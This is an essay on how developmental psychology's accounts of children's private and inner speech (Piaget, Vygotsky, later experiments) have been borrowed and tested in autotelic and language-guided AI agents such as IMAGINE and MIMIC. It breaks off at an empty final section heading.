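# Language and self-set goals in children and in artificial agents: developmental psychology's claims and how far they have been tested

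## Piaget, Vygotsky and the idea of an agent that sets its own goals

An autotelic agent is a learning program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that generates its own goals, chooses which to pursue and judges whether it has reached them. The name combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). In most machine learning, an engineer sets the task and the score, and the program gets better at that task. People who build autotelic agents want a learner more like a child, who moves from grasping to stacking to drawing without being given a list of tasks, and they have turned to developmental psychology for ideas on how to build one. They take from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) the idea that children learn by acting on things. They take from Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934), who worked in the Soviet Union, the idea that children learn by talking with other people and later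 direct that talk at themselves. Research on play and curiosity offers possible explanations for why children are motivated to learn in these ways.

Building an artificial agent on a claim from developmental psychology raises the question of whether the claim is true of children, and the largely separate question of whether the agent could ever have shown it to be false.

### Learning from reward, and learning with goals

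In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings (say, the positions of its arm and some blocks on a table), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In the standard set-up, an engineer writes the reward function, which assigns the rewards. The agent observes only the rewards for the actions it takes, not the function itself.

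In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes both the state and a goal as input, so the same network can act differently in the same situation depending on the goal. In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) write a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a reward function that measures progress towards it. If the goal is to put a block at a certain spot, the description is the spot's coordinates, and the reward function returns 1 when the block lies within some small distance of them and 0 otherwise. If the goal is "grow any blue object", the description is that sentence, and the reward function is a classifier that checks whether it has come true.

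An agent that practises many goals with one policy can also learn from failed attempts, which is called hindsight learning. If it aims for the left corner and ends up in the right one, it can relabel the attempt as a successful example of reaching the right corner.

So far people have supplied the goals and the reward functions, but an autotelic agent supplies both itself. In the loop that Colas and colleagues set out in their survey, the agent observes its state, draws a goal from its own set, acts on that goal for an episode and scores the episode with its own reward function. It then updates its policy, its way of representing goals, its reward function and its rule for choosing the next goal. Intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something for its own sake, guides that choice. Colas and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based motivation, which rewards an agent for surprise, novelty or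 better predictions, from competence-based motivation, which rewards it for mastering goals it has set. Only competence-based motivation involves goals, so only agents driven by it count as autotelic.

Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if an engineer wrote the list of possible goals and the reward function for each. They also show that whether an agent qualifies can depend on where one draws its boundary. Agent57, a reinforcement learning system, chooses at the start of each episode how to weigh outside rewards against intrinsic ones. Its designers never described this as choosing a goal, but Agent57 is autotelic if the mechanism that chooses counts as part of the agent and the weighting counts as a goal. "Sets its own goals" therefore covers everything from choosing from an engineer's list to inventing goals nobody had thought of. The comparison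 with a child is convincing only for agents closer to the inventive end of that range.

Success is also hard to measure. An ordinary agent can be judged by its score, but an agent that makes up its own goals has no agreed score. Colas and colleagues use proxies instead: how much of the environment the agent visits, how well it does on goals held out of its training, and how fast it later learns an assigned task. They concede that the experimenter's choice of held-out goals biases the result, and they think people will eventually have to judge such agents subjectively, by probing what each one has become good at. That may be the right way to judge the agents, but it makes them harder to use for testing claims about development, because a test needs a result that would count as failure.

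### Two accounts of the child

For Piaget, thought grows out of action. A baby begins with several separate spaces, including one for the mouth and another for touch and movement, each centred on its own body. At about eighteen months these merge into one space in which its body is an object among others. Logic also develops from the co-ordination of actions, though later, and its roots lie deeper than language. The obstacle throughout is what Piaget called egocentrism, the child's failure to distinguish its own point of view from other possible ones, rather than selfishness. Developers of artificial agents have kept the part of this account in which the child learns by acting. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, credit Piaget with showing that children set their own goals and shape their own learning as they interact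 with the physical world.

In Vygotsky's account, higher abilities such as planning or deliberate attention appear between people before they appear within the child, and internalization is the passage from one to the other. *Towards a Vygotskyan Cognitive Robotics* (Mirolli and Parisi, 2011) describes the sequence for roboticists. A child who cannot manage a task asks an adult, who helps her with instructions such as "look at this part" or "do that first." When she faces a similar task alone, she says the words to herself. This is private speech, talk that is audible but addressed to nobody else. With practice it shortens, falls silent and becomes inner speech. Vygotsky expected help to matter most in what he called the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

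Piaget and Vygotsky disagreed about children's talk to themselves. Piaget called it egocentric speech. He recorded young children at play and found that it made up between 44 and 47 per cent of what children said in their seventh year. An extract from his book in New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child* includes typical lines such as "I'm drawing a hat". He thought the talk accompanied the child's activity but did not help with it, and that it faded at seven or eight, when children begin to want to work with others. In this early theory, thought starts out private and driven by wishes, passes through an egocentric stage, and becomes social late and under pressure.

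Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, reversed Piaget's order. He argued that speech is social from the start, because children first use it for contact with other people. Later it divides into speech for communicating with others and speech the child addresses to herself. She uses the second kind to plan, and it eventually becomes silent inner speech. His main evidence was that children's talk to themselves almost doubled when he put obstacles in their way, which would be odd if the talk only accompanied what they were doing.

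Vygotsky died in 1934, and the two never debated in person. Piaget's reply, *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks* (1962), came some twenty-five years late and conceded a good deal. He fully accepted the hypothesis that egocentric speech is the starting point of inner speech. He also admitted that the amount of egocentric speech varies so much with setting that his percentages could not measure egocentrism as he had hoped. But he rejected the claim that a child's talk to herself is just as social as her talk to others and differs only in function. He pointed out that a new lecturer may address a full hall and still be talking for himself, because he has not learned to see the subject as his students do. In Piaget's view, people learn to speak from another's point of view by co-operating with others.

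The remaining dispute between Piaget and Vygotsky is narrower than the one usually associated with their names. It concerns how much a child must learn before her speech takes account of another mind, and both men thought that other people help her learn it. According to an editor's note to Vygotsky's chapter, his criticism hardly applies to Piaget's later theories, and Obukhova (2016) reports that nobody in Russian psychology still believes Vygotsky demolished Piaget. Calling an artificial agent "Piagetian" or "Vygotskian" therefore marks a difference of emphasis, and an agent that does well with a social partner does not refute Piaget.

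### From robots in society to Vygotskian agents

Roboticists took up the contrast in the 1990s. Dautenhahn and Billard (1999), in *Studying robot social cognition within a developmental psychology framework*, set Piaget's "solitary thinker" against Vygotsky's "child in society" and judged Vygotsky the better guide for building social robots. In support, they presented a robot that learned a simple proto-language from a teacher, a humanoid doll that interacted with a person by imitation, and a mobile robot whose movements became synchronised with a human's. These machines show that robots can be built on Vygotsky's ideas, but they are little evidence for him over Piaget, who never denied that children learn from teachers. The experiments in *Bringing up robots or - the psychology of socially intelligent robots* explicitly assume that anyone who studies a robot's cognitive development must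 consider the "robot in society". That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the experiments cannot also be used as evidence for it.

Zlatev's *The epigenesis of meaning in human beings, and possibly in robots* (2001) divided human development into episodic, mimetic and symbolic stages, and suggested that a robot with a similar history might develop intentionality and meaning. His support for this conjecture was a thought experiment.

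Mirolli and Parisi were the most careful about what a robot can prove. They wrote that building a system that reproduces a phenomenon provides a "candidate explanation", and that it is "possible – even though by no means certain" that nature works the same way. In one case they had evidence from both machines and people. In neural network simulations, attaching words to objects sped up the learning of categories, apparently because the repeated word "red" makes the network's internal responses to red cars and red apples more alike. Experiments with people from nine months old to adulthood found that names help them form categories too. This is good evidence that labels help, but it does not test Vygotsky's more specific claim that a child comes to give herself the help that others once gave her. Cangelosi and colleagues made a stronger claim in a roadmap for developmental robotics, where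 they proposed robots as a tool that can validate theoretical hypotheses. A robot alone cannot validate a hypothesis about children, so Mirolli and Parisi's wording is safer.

According to the Inria group, AI researchers then neglected these insights for a decade. The group returned to them through its work on autotelic agents. In 2020 it published IMAGINE, an agent that invents goals by recombining words from the goal descriptions it has heard. A blog post from the same year, *Language as a Cognitive Tool*, called for "Vygotskian" agents that would use language to reason and plan as well as to communicate. The 2022 paper by Colas and colleagues developed this proposal into a research programme.

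The autotelic agents of the time set themselves very concrete goals, mostly to reproduce a target image or position. They drew these goals from effects they had already experienced, so they could hardly invent new ones. To address this, Colas and colleagues proposed placing such agents in a social and cultural world and set two requirements for them.

The agent must exploit the structure of the language it hears. If people keep telling it to grasp red objects, its policy becomes sensitive to colour. If it has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green ones on the table, it can often grasp green ones without further training, because the sentences are made of reusable parts. Colas and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that exposure to language by itself reorganises the brain.

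The agent must also learn to produce such language for itself, because it is not autonomous if it still needs somebody to supply the sentences. This follows Vygotsky's idea of internalization. The agent builds an internal model of its social partner and generates the descriptions, plans, explanations or goals that the partner used to offer. These need not be complete sentences. Colas and colleagues also count the internal activity of a network that is learning to produce sentences, whether or not anything uses those sentences, and call it distributed inner speech. This is a very broad use of "speech", since any network that is also trained to write captions would qualify.

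The meaning of "internalization" varies just as much. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) assesses existing agents against a checklist of what a teachable child can do, and marks IMAGINE as lacking internalization. A year later, the programme paper, which shares two authors with the first, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, describes IMAGINE as an agent that internalises the production of language. Both descriptions could be correct, because they use the word differently. The checklist looks for guidance and judgement of the sort a tutor gives, while the programme paper requires only that the agent generate its own descriptions and goals.

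The programme's weakest step is its central inference, that if some higher human abilities require language, artificial agents should use it too. A machine might reach the same abilities by another route, and the premise about humans is disputed, as Colas and colleagues acknowledge when they survey positions ranging from language as mere communication to language as the vehicle of thought. The programme's main support is its long list of systems in which language improved generalisation, exploration or planning. These results are a decent argument for building agents with language but thin evidence for Vygotsky, because an agent can benefit from words without having internalised them from a partner in the way he described.

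Researchers still use the psychologists' vocabulary for newer agents. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), a model that handles both images and text writes descriptions of demonstrated behaviour, and a smaller network learns from them to generate "inner speech" for an agent that imitates people. The designers call the descriptions scaffolding, the psychologists' word for help that a tutor fits to a learner's ability and withdraws as the learner improves.

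### Cited, built in, tested

A study of an artificial agent can use a developmental idea at three levels. It can cite the idea as inspiration without changing the design. Its designers can assume the idea and build the agent to work that way. Or they can test the idea by varying that part of the design, so that the results could contradict it.

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) cites research on exploratory play to motivate an interest in agents that choose their own goals, then argues in terms of reinforcement learning. Similarly, a paper might open with Vygotsky on how children talk themselves through difficult tasks, then describe a robot that tidies a playroom in silence. There is nothing wrong with using the research as motivation, provided nobody later counts the paper as evidence about play.

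Now suppose the robot generates a short sentence, such as "books on the shelf", before each movement, and its policy takes that sentence as an input. The engineers have built self-directed talk into the robot. If it tidies the room, they have a working robot, but the success could be due to the extra computation, the training data or a playroom that was easy to tidy. The trial could not have produced evidence against the idea that self-directed talk helps.

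To test the idea, the engineers would train a second robot, identical but mute, and perhaps a third whose sentences they shuffle, so that it talks as much but to no purpose. If the mute robot tidied just as well, the claim that such talk helps would have failed for this design. Even if the talking robot did clearly better, Vygotsky's own claim would remain untested, because he held that the talk comes from other people. To test that, the engineers would need to compare a robot that first follows a partner's spoken advice and then learns to generate it with one that makes up its own sentences from the first day.

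A clean result would show only that the mechanism is sufficient to produce the improvement in this robot and this playroom. Children might improve through a different mechanism, or use the same one for a different reason. To draw conclusions about children, the engineers would need to compare the robot's data with children's. For example, if the robot talks most on the hardest jobs and less with practice, they could check whether children do the same on comparable jobs. The comparison is worth much more if a rival design, one without the social beginning, predicts a different pattern, since otherwise a match with the children would not favour either design.

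## How children's talk to themselves comes to guide what they do

To compare a robot's self-talk with a child's, psychologists need to know what the child's self-talk does. Vygotsky thought it guides her actions, and that it can do this because people first used words to direct one another. Later research has found good evidence that self-talk guides action, but weaker evidence that this ability has a social origin.

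### From other people's words to the child's own

A child first follows an adult's instructions, then starts to direct other people, and later gives instructions to herself. A father tells his daughter to put the big block at the bottom, and before long she is telling him which block to pass. Vissers, Tomas and Law (2020), in *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children*, write that children begin to give themselves instructions aloud at three or four years. Geva and Fernyhough (2019), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, add that the child is then directing herself with words she had used to direct others, so she is doing more than repeating what adults told her.

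Vygotsky noticed that children's remarks to themselves at first marked the end of an activity or a turning point in it, later moved to the middle, and finally came at the beginning, where they could serve as a plan. He compared this with the way children name their drawings. A small child draws and then decides what the drawing is, a slightly older one names it when it is half done, and later still the child decides beforehand what to draw. Duncan and Pratt (1997) likewise treat an increase in talk that precedes action as the sign of verbal planning.

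As the talk moves forward, it also gets shorter. Vygotsky explains why in *Thinking and Speech* (1934), a fuller English text of the same book. Someone who asks why a clock has stopped and hears "The clock fell" learns something new only from "fell", because he already had the clock in mind. A child talking to herself always has her subject in mind and can leave it out, which makes her hard for anyone else to follow. Vygotsky found that the features that make such talk obscure were almost missing at three and close to their peak at seven, while the amount of talk fell towards nothing over the same years. He thought this counted heavily against Piaget, because if the habit were dying out, these features should have faded too.

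Eventually children's talk to themselves becomes silent. Vygotsky compared this change to a child who stops counting on her fingers and counts in her head. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, had described inner speech as ordinary speech that gets quieter until it is silent, but Vygotsky thought that the talk changes in purpose and grammar before it becomes silent, and that a single word may come to stand for a whole situation. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, a review of the research, give the example of "interview", which in silent speech might mean the appointment and also the worry, the hopes and the need to prepare. Fernyhough calls this condensed inner speech, and has proposed that people return to fuller sentences under stress or when a problem gets hard.

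### Obstacles, and the argument with Piaget

Vygotsky almost doubled children's talk to themselves by putting small obstacles in their way. A child would get ready to draw and find that there was no paper, or no pencil of the colour he needed. Without these obstacles, such talk made up a slightly smaller share of children's speech than Piaget had found. One child who could not find a blue pencil told himself that he would use the red one and wet it, so that it would darken and look blue.

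Vygotsky also gave weight to the case of a five-and-a-half-year-old boy whose pencil point broke while he was drawing a streetcar. The boy muttered that it was broken, took up watercolours, and drew a streetcar damaged in a crash, talking to himself now and then about the change. Vygotsky thought the remark had so obviously altered the drawing that nobody could take it for a by-product. That conclusion is too strong, because seeing the pencil break could have prompted both the remark and the new picture.

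The doubling is better evidence, because Vygotsky introduced the difficulty himself and the talk followed. But it shows only that difficulty produces talk, not that talk helps with the difficulty. A child may grumble more when things go wrong, and Vygotsky allowed that the talk also releases tension. For evidence that talk helps, he relied partly on the older children, who often studied the problem in silence and then solved it. When asked what they had been thinking, they gave answers that resembled what preschoolers said aloud. He concluded that the talk had gone "underground" instead of dying out.

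Vygotsky then looked for an experiment where his account and Piaget's predicted opposite results. Isolating a child from other people should increase self-directed talk if, as Piaget held, it came from thinking not yet adapted to others, but reduce it if, as Vygotsky held, it was social speech not yet fully separated from talk to others. Vygotsky measured each child's self-directed talk in an ordinary group and then changed the setting. Among deaf children, or children who spoke another language, it disappeared in most cases and fell on average eightfold in the rest. It fell about sixfold when the child was among strangers, at a table in a corner, or alone in a room. It fell by a factor of 5.4 when the child sat far from others in a large hall, when an orchestra or other loud noise drowned him out, or when the experimenter allowed him only to whisper.

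The drops are large and all in the direction Vygotsky predicted, but his description gives average ratios without the number of children or how much the ratios varied. It is also unclear what a share of all the child's talk means for a child alone in a room. The larger problem is that the result does not rule out Piaget's account. Piaget had observed that children talk this way in company and believe that others understand them, and if the talk is a clumsy attempt to communicate, it should also fall when nobody can follow it.

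A more recent experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe three- and four-year-olds who tried a new sorting task with or without another person in the room. The children commented aloud more when someone was there, while their mumbled and unfinished remarks hardly changed. The reviewers find this consistent with both Vygotsky's view and the idea that self-talk is failed communication. These experiments do establish that audible self-talk depends on a possible listener, which matters when researchers record children alone in a laboratory.

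### When children do it

Modern researchers sort children's talk by fixed rules. In *A proposal for monitoring the process of internalization following Galperin's conception*, Rivera Valdez, López Cortés and García Flores (2023) count a remark as social if the child looks at or touches someone while making it, refers to what another person has said, or speaks within two seconds of them. All other remarks count as private. They then grade the private remarks, from chatter unrelated to the task, through audible comments on it, to whispers and silent lip movements.

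According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, children start talking to themselves at two or three, do it regularly between three and eight, and do it most at around five. Signs of silent speech increase as the audible kind declines. Geva and Fernyhough place the peak between four and seven. Vygotsky described roughly the same rise and fall, but he expected the talk to disappear around the start of school. Many children keep it up well into primary school, and adults do it too. Talking to oneself also has uses besides guiding action, such as pretending, practising what to say to someone, and managing feelings. The talk that persists may not help in the same way as earlier talk. In a comparison of children aged 5 to 17 that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite, five-year-olds performed better when they talked aloud more, but older children did not, although they still talked.

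Rivera Valdez and colleagues recorded 86 preschoolers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, in three school grades with average ages of about four, five and six. Their index of internalization, the number of task-related private remarks per minute, rose from 0.26 to 2.19 to 3.09 across the grades, but the rise is hard to attribute to age alone. They recorded the youngest grade during free play in groups of four and tested the older two individually on a puzzle, so the first increase mixes age with setting. The older two grades are comparable, but children in both made about 4.2 or 4.3 such remarks on average. The rate per minute seems to have risen between those grades mainly because the oldest children finished sooner.

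### Talk, difficulty and success

The puzzle was the Tower of London, which psychologists use to study planning. A child rearranges three coloured rings on three pegs to match an experimenter's model, moving one ring at a time. A problem that takes five moves requires more thinking ahead than one that takes two.

In *Private speech on an executive task*, Fernyhough and Fradley (2005) gave 46 children aged five and six four puzzles of increasing difficulty on each of two occasions. According to the summary in *Self‐directed speech and attention deficit hyperactive disorder‐like behaviours*, the children talked to themselves most on puzzles of middling difficulty and little on those that were easy or very hard. Fernyhough and Fradley's explanation is that children no longer need to talk through an easy puzzle, and that talking doesn't help with one that is beyond them. This refines Vygotsky's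 finding about obstacles, since talk should rise with difficulty only up to a point. It also fits his zone of proximal development, although the children worked without the help that defines the zone.

The evidence is mixed on whether children who talk to themselves do better. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010), in *The roles of private speech and inner speech in planning*, cite work in which preschoolers' private speech during spatial puzzles correlated with their success at the time and later. *Private speech*, a comparison of a language model's self-talk with children's, also cites studies in which children who often talked to themselves persisted longer on hard tasks. However, *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens* reports that frequent audible talk about a task may go with weaker inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response. In the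 Mexican study, a child's main type of speech did not significantly predict their puzzle score (p = 0.064). It did predict speed, but the slow children were those who mostly talked to other people, which itself takes time.

None of these correlations shows that the talk helps. A difficult puzzle can make a child both talk more and fail more, which would hide any benefit, while an able or well-spoken child may talk more and succeed more even if the talk does not help. Similarly, *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* notes that preschoolers who talk to themselves often show stronger vocabulary growth, but it leaves open which causes which.

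### What happens when children cannot talk to themselves

To show that self-talk affects performance, an experimenter has to prevent it. Asking people to keep quiet is not enough because, as *Private Speech Amount Predicts Memory Performance* (2023) points out, they may switch to inner speech and do just as well. Psychologists therefore use articulatory suppression, in which the participant repeats something irrelevant, such as the days of the week, while working on the task. This interferes with both audible and silent speech. Because doing any two things at once is hard, a good experiment compares suppression with a second task that needs no words, such as tapping a foot.

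Lidstone and colleagues tested this with children aged seven to ten on the Tower of London. In their first experiment, blocking speech made no difference, which they attributed to the children not planning. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it would be weak without their second experiment, in which they made the children plan ahead before moving. This time the children did worse with their speech blocked than with the wordless task. On problems of medium difficulty, performance dropped most among the children who talked to themselves most under ordinary conditions. This is the best evidence that self-directed speech helps a child reach a goal, because the experimenters controlled whether the children could use it, and performance dropped where Fernyhough and Fradley's results would lead one to expect.

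Vissers and colleagues warn that when people repeat words to suppress inner speech, any drop in performance may come from the strain of doing two unfamiliar tasks at once. A foot-tapping comparison rules this out only if tapping is about as distracting as repeating words. Suppression also cannot distinguish full silent sentences from condensed inner speech.

*Verbal mediation of cognition in children with Specific Language Impairment*, by Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough, compared 21 children with language impairments, aged seven to eleven, with 21 others of the same age and non-verbal intelligence. Blocking speech affected both groups similarly. Vissers and colleagues report that the language-impaired children nevertheless solved fewer puzzles and that their private speech was less internalized. They seem to have relied on self-directed speech as other children do, but to have turned it inward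 later.

Prompting or teaching children to talk to themselves also helps in some cases. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe tasks in which a child must switch from one sorting rule to another, which three- to five-year-olds find hard. Prompting younger children to label things aloud helps them, while older children gain little, presumably because they already do it silently. Vissers and colleagues cite a study in which teaching children with language impairments to guide themselves with speech improved their planning. These results do not establish that children ordinarily learn self-talk from adults in this way.

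### What language does for thought

A child can use words to guide what she does whether or not she needs them to think, and views differ on how much thought depends on language. The most modest view is that language only carries finished thoughts from one person to another. Watson took the opposite extreme and held that thinking is silent speech. Vygotsky rejected both views and argued that thought and speech have separate roots, citing Wolfgang Köhler's work on apes that showed the beginnings of intelligence without speech. He held that the two lines of development meet in children, and that speech then reshapes the intelligence already there. Daniel Dennett similarly proposed that learning a language reorganises the brain. Another possibility is that people can think without language but often think better with it, because words help them keep a rule or plan in mind.

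The strongest evidence for the communication view comes from people with severe aphasia, who can still reason after brain damage has taken much of their language. This is a serious problem for Watson, whose view implies that reasoning should go when speech goes. It is less of a problem for Vygotsky, because these people learned to talk and think long before the damage, and language may already have shaped their thinking. Geva and Fernyhough also report patients whose inner speech survives although their spoken language is badly impaired, and others with the reverse pattern. Showing that someone reasons without words therefore requires testing inner speech as well as conversation.

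Evidence from deaf children bears more directly on development, because many of them have hearing parents and get less early conversation than those whose parents sign. Vissers and colleagues report that deaf and hard-of-hearing children with deaf parents sign to themselves more often, and more maturely, than those with hearing parents. In another study, deaf parents who had signed to their deaf children from birth rated the children's planning, memory and self-control as normal for their age. This is some of the best support for Vygotsky's claim that private speech grows out of conversation, and it shows that private speech does not require a voice. However, the evidence is not experimental, and families with deaf and hearing parents differ in other ways. The ratings also came from the parents.

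Some adults report little inner speech, which is a problem for the view that people need it to guide themselves. How many do so depends on how researchers ask. In *Relationships between Self-Talk, Inner Speech, Mind Wandering, Mindfulness, Self-Concept Clarity, and Self-Regulation*, Racy and Morin (2024) gave questionnaires to 227 Canadian students, who rarely reported having no inner speech. Other researchers interrupt people at random moments to ask what is in their minds, and they find far more variety. Vissers and colleagues give an estimate that adults use inner speech in full sentences about 20 per cent of the time. Defenders of the theory can reply that people don't notice condensed inner speech. That may be so, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because a person's report of having no inner speech would no longer count as evidence against it.

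Racy and Morin found only weak correlations, from −0.16 to 0.21, between kinds of self-talk and self-regulation in students' answers. These results give little support to the view that more self-talk means more self-control. They also rely on students' opinions of their own habits, which are a poor guide to what happens during a task.

Experiments that block adults' inner speech are more informative, and they support the view of language as a tool. In one that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, adults switched between judgements when cued. Blocking inner speech slowed the switch when the cue was the letter S but not when it was the whole word SHAPE, so inner speech apparently mattered when people had to supply the word themselves. Adults' results on planning puzzles conflict. One study found that blocking speech made them use more moves, and another found no effect. If language were the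 vehicle of planning, blocking it should impair adults more consistently than this. The puzzles are mostly spatial, and the reviewers suggest that children may rely on words because their spatial memory is weaker.

### Steering towards a goal, and choosing one

Self-directed speech could help a child reach a goal without helping her think of one, and the experiments have mostly studied how children reach goals. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that research on children's verbal planning has used tower puzzles almost exclusively. The experimenter sets the goal in these puzzles. Rivera Valdez and colleagues, for instance, told the children to make their toy look the same as the model. *Task difficulty and private speech in typically developing and at-risk preschool children* (2022) used Duplo construction and card sorting with 77 three- and four-year-olds. Those tasks also have a right answer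 that the child did not choose.

Vygotsky's drawing sessions come closer to testing self-set goals, because a child drawing freely has some say in what to make. The child without a blue pencil changed only his means, while the boy with the streetcar changed the goal itself. His case is therefore more relevant to self-set goals than anything in the tower studies, but he is one boy, and nobody knows what he would have drawn had he kept quiet. The order in which children learn to name their drawings suggests that words gradually shift from describing a result to setting an aim, but it does not show whether the words help produce the aim or only express it.

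Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study of 148 five-year-olds in which those with an imaginary companion used more whispered or muttered private speech during free play. The difference held after the researchers controlled for family background, vocabulary and overall talkativeness. Inventive children may talk to themselves more, or talking to themselves may help children invent. Researchers could test this by blocking children's speech during free play, as Lidstone and colleagues did during puzzles, and counting how many different things the children set out to do.

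## Self-directed speech built into machines

Artificial agents should give cleaner evidence than children on whether self-talk helps, because engineers can remove an agent's self-talk without distracting it. Some such evidence exists, but most engineers were trying to build a better agent rather than test Vygotsky's theory, and they often stopped once the agent improved.

### Four kinds of speech for oneself

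Colas and colleagues identified four kinds of language that agents had learned to generate for themselves by 2022: descriptions, plans, explanations and goals.

Descriptions come from a captioner, a network that takes in a record of what the agent saw and did and outputs a sentence about it. For example, a person might watch a robot in a playroom and comment on its attempts with sentences like "you put the red block in the box". The captioner learns to generate the comments the person would have made, so the robot can then label its own attempts. If the robot aims for the box but knocks the block under the table, the captioner outputs "put the red block under the table", and the robot can use that label for hindsight learning. If the captioner confuses red with orange, the robot will practise on false labels.

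A plan generator takes in a task and the current situation and outputs a series of smaller instructions, which a separate low-level policy carries out. "Tidy the books" becomes "pick up the nearest book" and then "carry it to the shelf". The same short instructions recur in many tasks, so what the low-level policy learns in one carries over to others. In AlfWorld, a research environment, engineers trained the plan generator in a text-only household, where goals, actions and observations were all sentences, then used it to instruct an agent in a simulated house.

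An explanation generator takes in a problem and outputs a reason for the answer. In one set of experiments, a program had to pick the odd one out from several objects and was also trained to say why it was odd. The explanation affects the choice only through training, since it is never fed back into the program. To produce "it is the only striped one", the network has to represent stripes, and the same network chooses the object. Programs that learned to explain got better at problems about relations and causes.

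A goal generator, such as the one in IMAGINE, takes sentences the agent already knows and produces new ones for it to pursue as goals, so the agent practises a wider range of goals.

Plans and goals must be put into words because another part of the agent acts on them. The explanations in the odd-one-out task only shape the network's internal representations, which Colas and colleagues call distributed inner speech. Captions can work either way, because an agent can use them to relabel its attempts or learn to produce them only as an extra training task, which in one case helped it generalise to new tasks.

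If an agent acts on sentences it writes out, engineers can remove them from the finished agent and see whether it gets worse, much as psychologists block a child's speech during a puzzle. If captioning only shaped the network during training, the finished agent has no sentences to remove, so engineers must train another agent without captioning and compare the two. Better performance by the captioned agent supports Dennett's idea that exposure to language reorganises the mind, but it has little to do with a child who talks herself through a puzzle.

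### MIMIC, an agent that acts on its own captions

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* puts written-out speech, or something derived from it, between what an agent sees and what it does. Its system, MIMIC, learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions that people took in recorded demonstrations. Plain behaviour cloning has trouble when people do the same job in different ways. MIMIC's designers suggest that people in identical situations act differently partly because they are telling themselves different things, so they add a variable $m$, for inner speech, between the state $s$ and the action $a$:

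$$p(a \mid s) = \int p(a \mid s, m)\, p(m \mid s)\, dm$$

The probability that a person takes an action is an average over everything she might be telling herself, weighted by how likely she is to be saying each thing. One network, the speech generator, computes $p(m \mid s)$, the probability of speech $m$ given observation $s$. Another, the policy, computes $p(a \mid s, m)$ and uses it to choose an action $a$ based on both the observation and the speech.

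Nobody had recorded the demonstrators' thoughts, so the designers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent them. They showed it eight clips at a time and asked it to write, as the demonstrator, the thoughts that set each clip apart. It produced lines such as "I approach directly, then rotate in place to align perfectly." Another network turned each line into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which MIMIC uses as speech. The policy learned to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the state and the vector, while the speech generator learned to produce the vector from recent images. GPT-4o is not used after training. The generator produces a new vector after a set number of steps, and the policy acts on it until the next. A user can also start the agent with a written description of how she wants the task done.

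The designers take three properties of inner speech from Vygotsky:

- Inner speech is predicative, meaning that it drops the subject, as in the clock that "fell". The designers read this as a preference for actions and relations over objects, and say that the policy's attention mechanism provides it. But the plain behaviour cloner they compare MIMIC with has the same mechanism.
- Inner speech is condensed. The speech generator squeezes its input through a narrow code, and a penalty in training, with weight $\beta$, sets how tightly. The designers liken the gradual change of this weight during training to a child's speech growing shorter. The vector itself, however, is the same length from the first day to the last.
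- Inner speech regulates behaviour over time. The generator therefore works from a stretch of recent history, and its output holds for many steps.

MIMIC was tested on robot-arm tasks and on *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. MIMIC's partner in the game was a program trained on games played by people. For the robot tasks, the table gives results for the version of MIMIC tuned for success, and for the game it gives the average shared score.

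| Task | Plain behaviour cloning | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a box | 66.5% | 80.2% |
| Aligning a box, from camera images | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| Sorting blocks, from camera images | 79.7% | 84.2% |
| Stacking two boxes | 48.8% | 60.7% |
| *Overcooked*, cramped room | 115.8 | 151.8 |
| *Overcooked*, ring-shaped kitchen | 113.0 | 121.0 |
| *Overcooked*, unequal sides | 215.8 | 227.6 |

MIMIC does better than plain cloning throughout, but some of the margin may come from tuning, since the designers searched for the best speech settings and plain cloning has none. On the box task, a separate version tuned for variety of behaviour scored 0.61 for variety, against 0.47 for plain cloning, while the version tuned for success scored only 0.42. When the designers built MIMIC on a stronger imitation method, success at aligning a box rose only from 85.4 to 88.1 per cent, although the gain in the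 cramped kitchen stayed large.

The most useful experiment, on the box task, replaced the speech with either a random vector or a code derived by sorting the demonstrations into eight clusters. MIMIC beat both, so the content of the captions does matter. But the random vector also beat plain cloning, so part of the benefit comes from having any extra input, perhaps because it lets the policy stick to one way of doing the task instead of switching between several.

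Evidence that the speech guides behaviour from moment to moment is weaker. To see what MIMIC's speech meant, the designers looked up the training caption closest to each new vector. In their example from the cramped kitchen, all four updates matched the same caption, about grabbing onions quickly. That looks more like a fixed style of play than step-by-step self-instruction. The designers also tested whether the agent followed written descriptions. GPT-4o judged the results and gave average marks of about four out of five. These marks are hard to interpret because GPT-4o had also written the descriptions, and the designers report no marks for behaviour paired with the wrong description.

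MIMIC does not set its own goals, as an autotelic agent would. The experimenters decide that the box must be aligned or the soup delivered, the demonstrators show how, and the speech varies only the manner in which the agent does it. The designers draw this contrast themselves. They say they do not claim to reproduce how people think, yet they conclude that their results validate the idea that internal language allows a more faithful model of human decision-making. Their evidence shows only how closely the agent's movements match people's. It cannot show that the captions match people's thoughts, because nobody knows what those were.

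### GPT-4o among the building blocks

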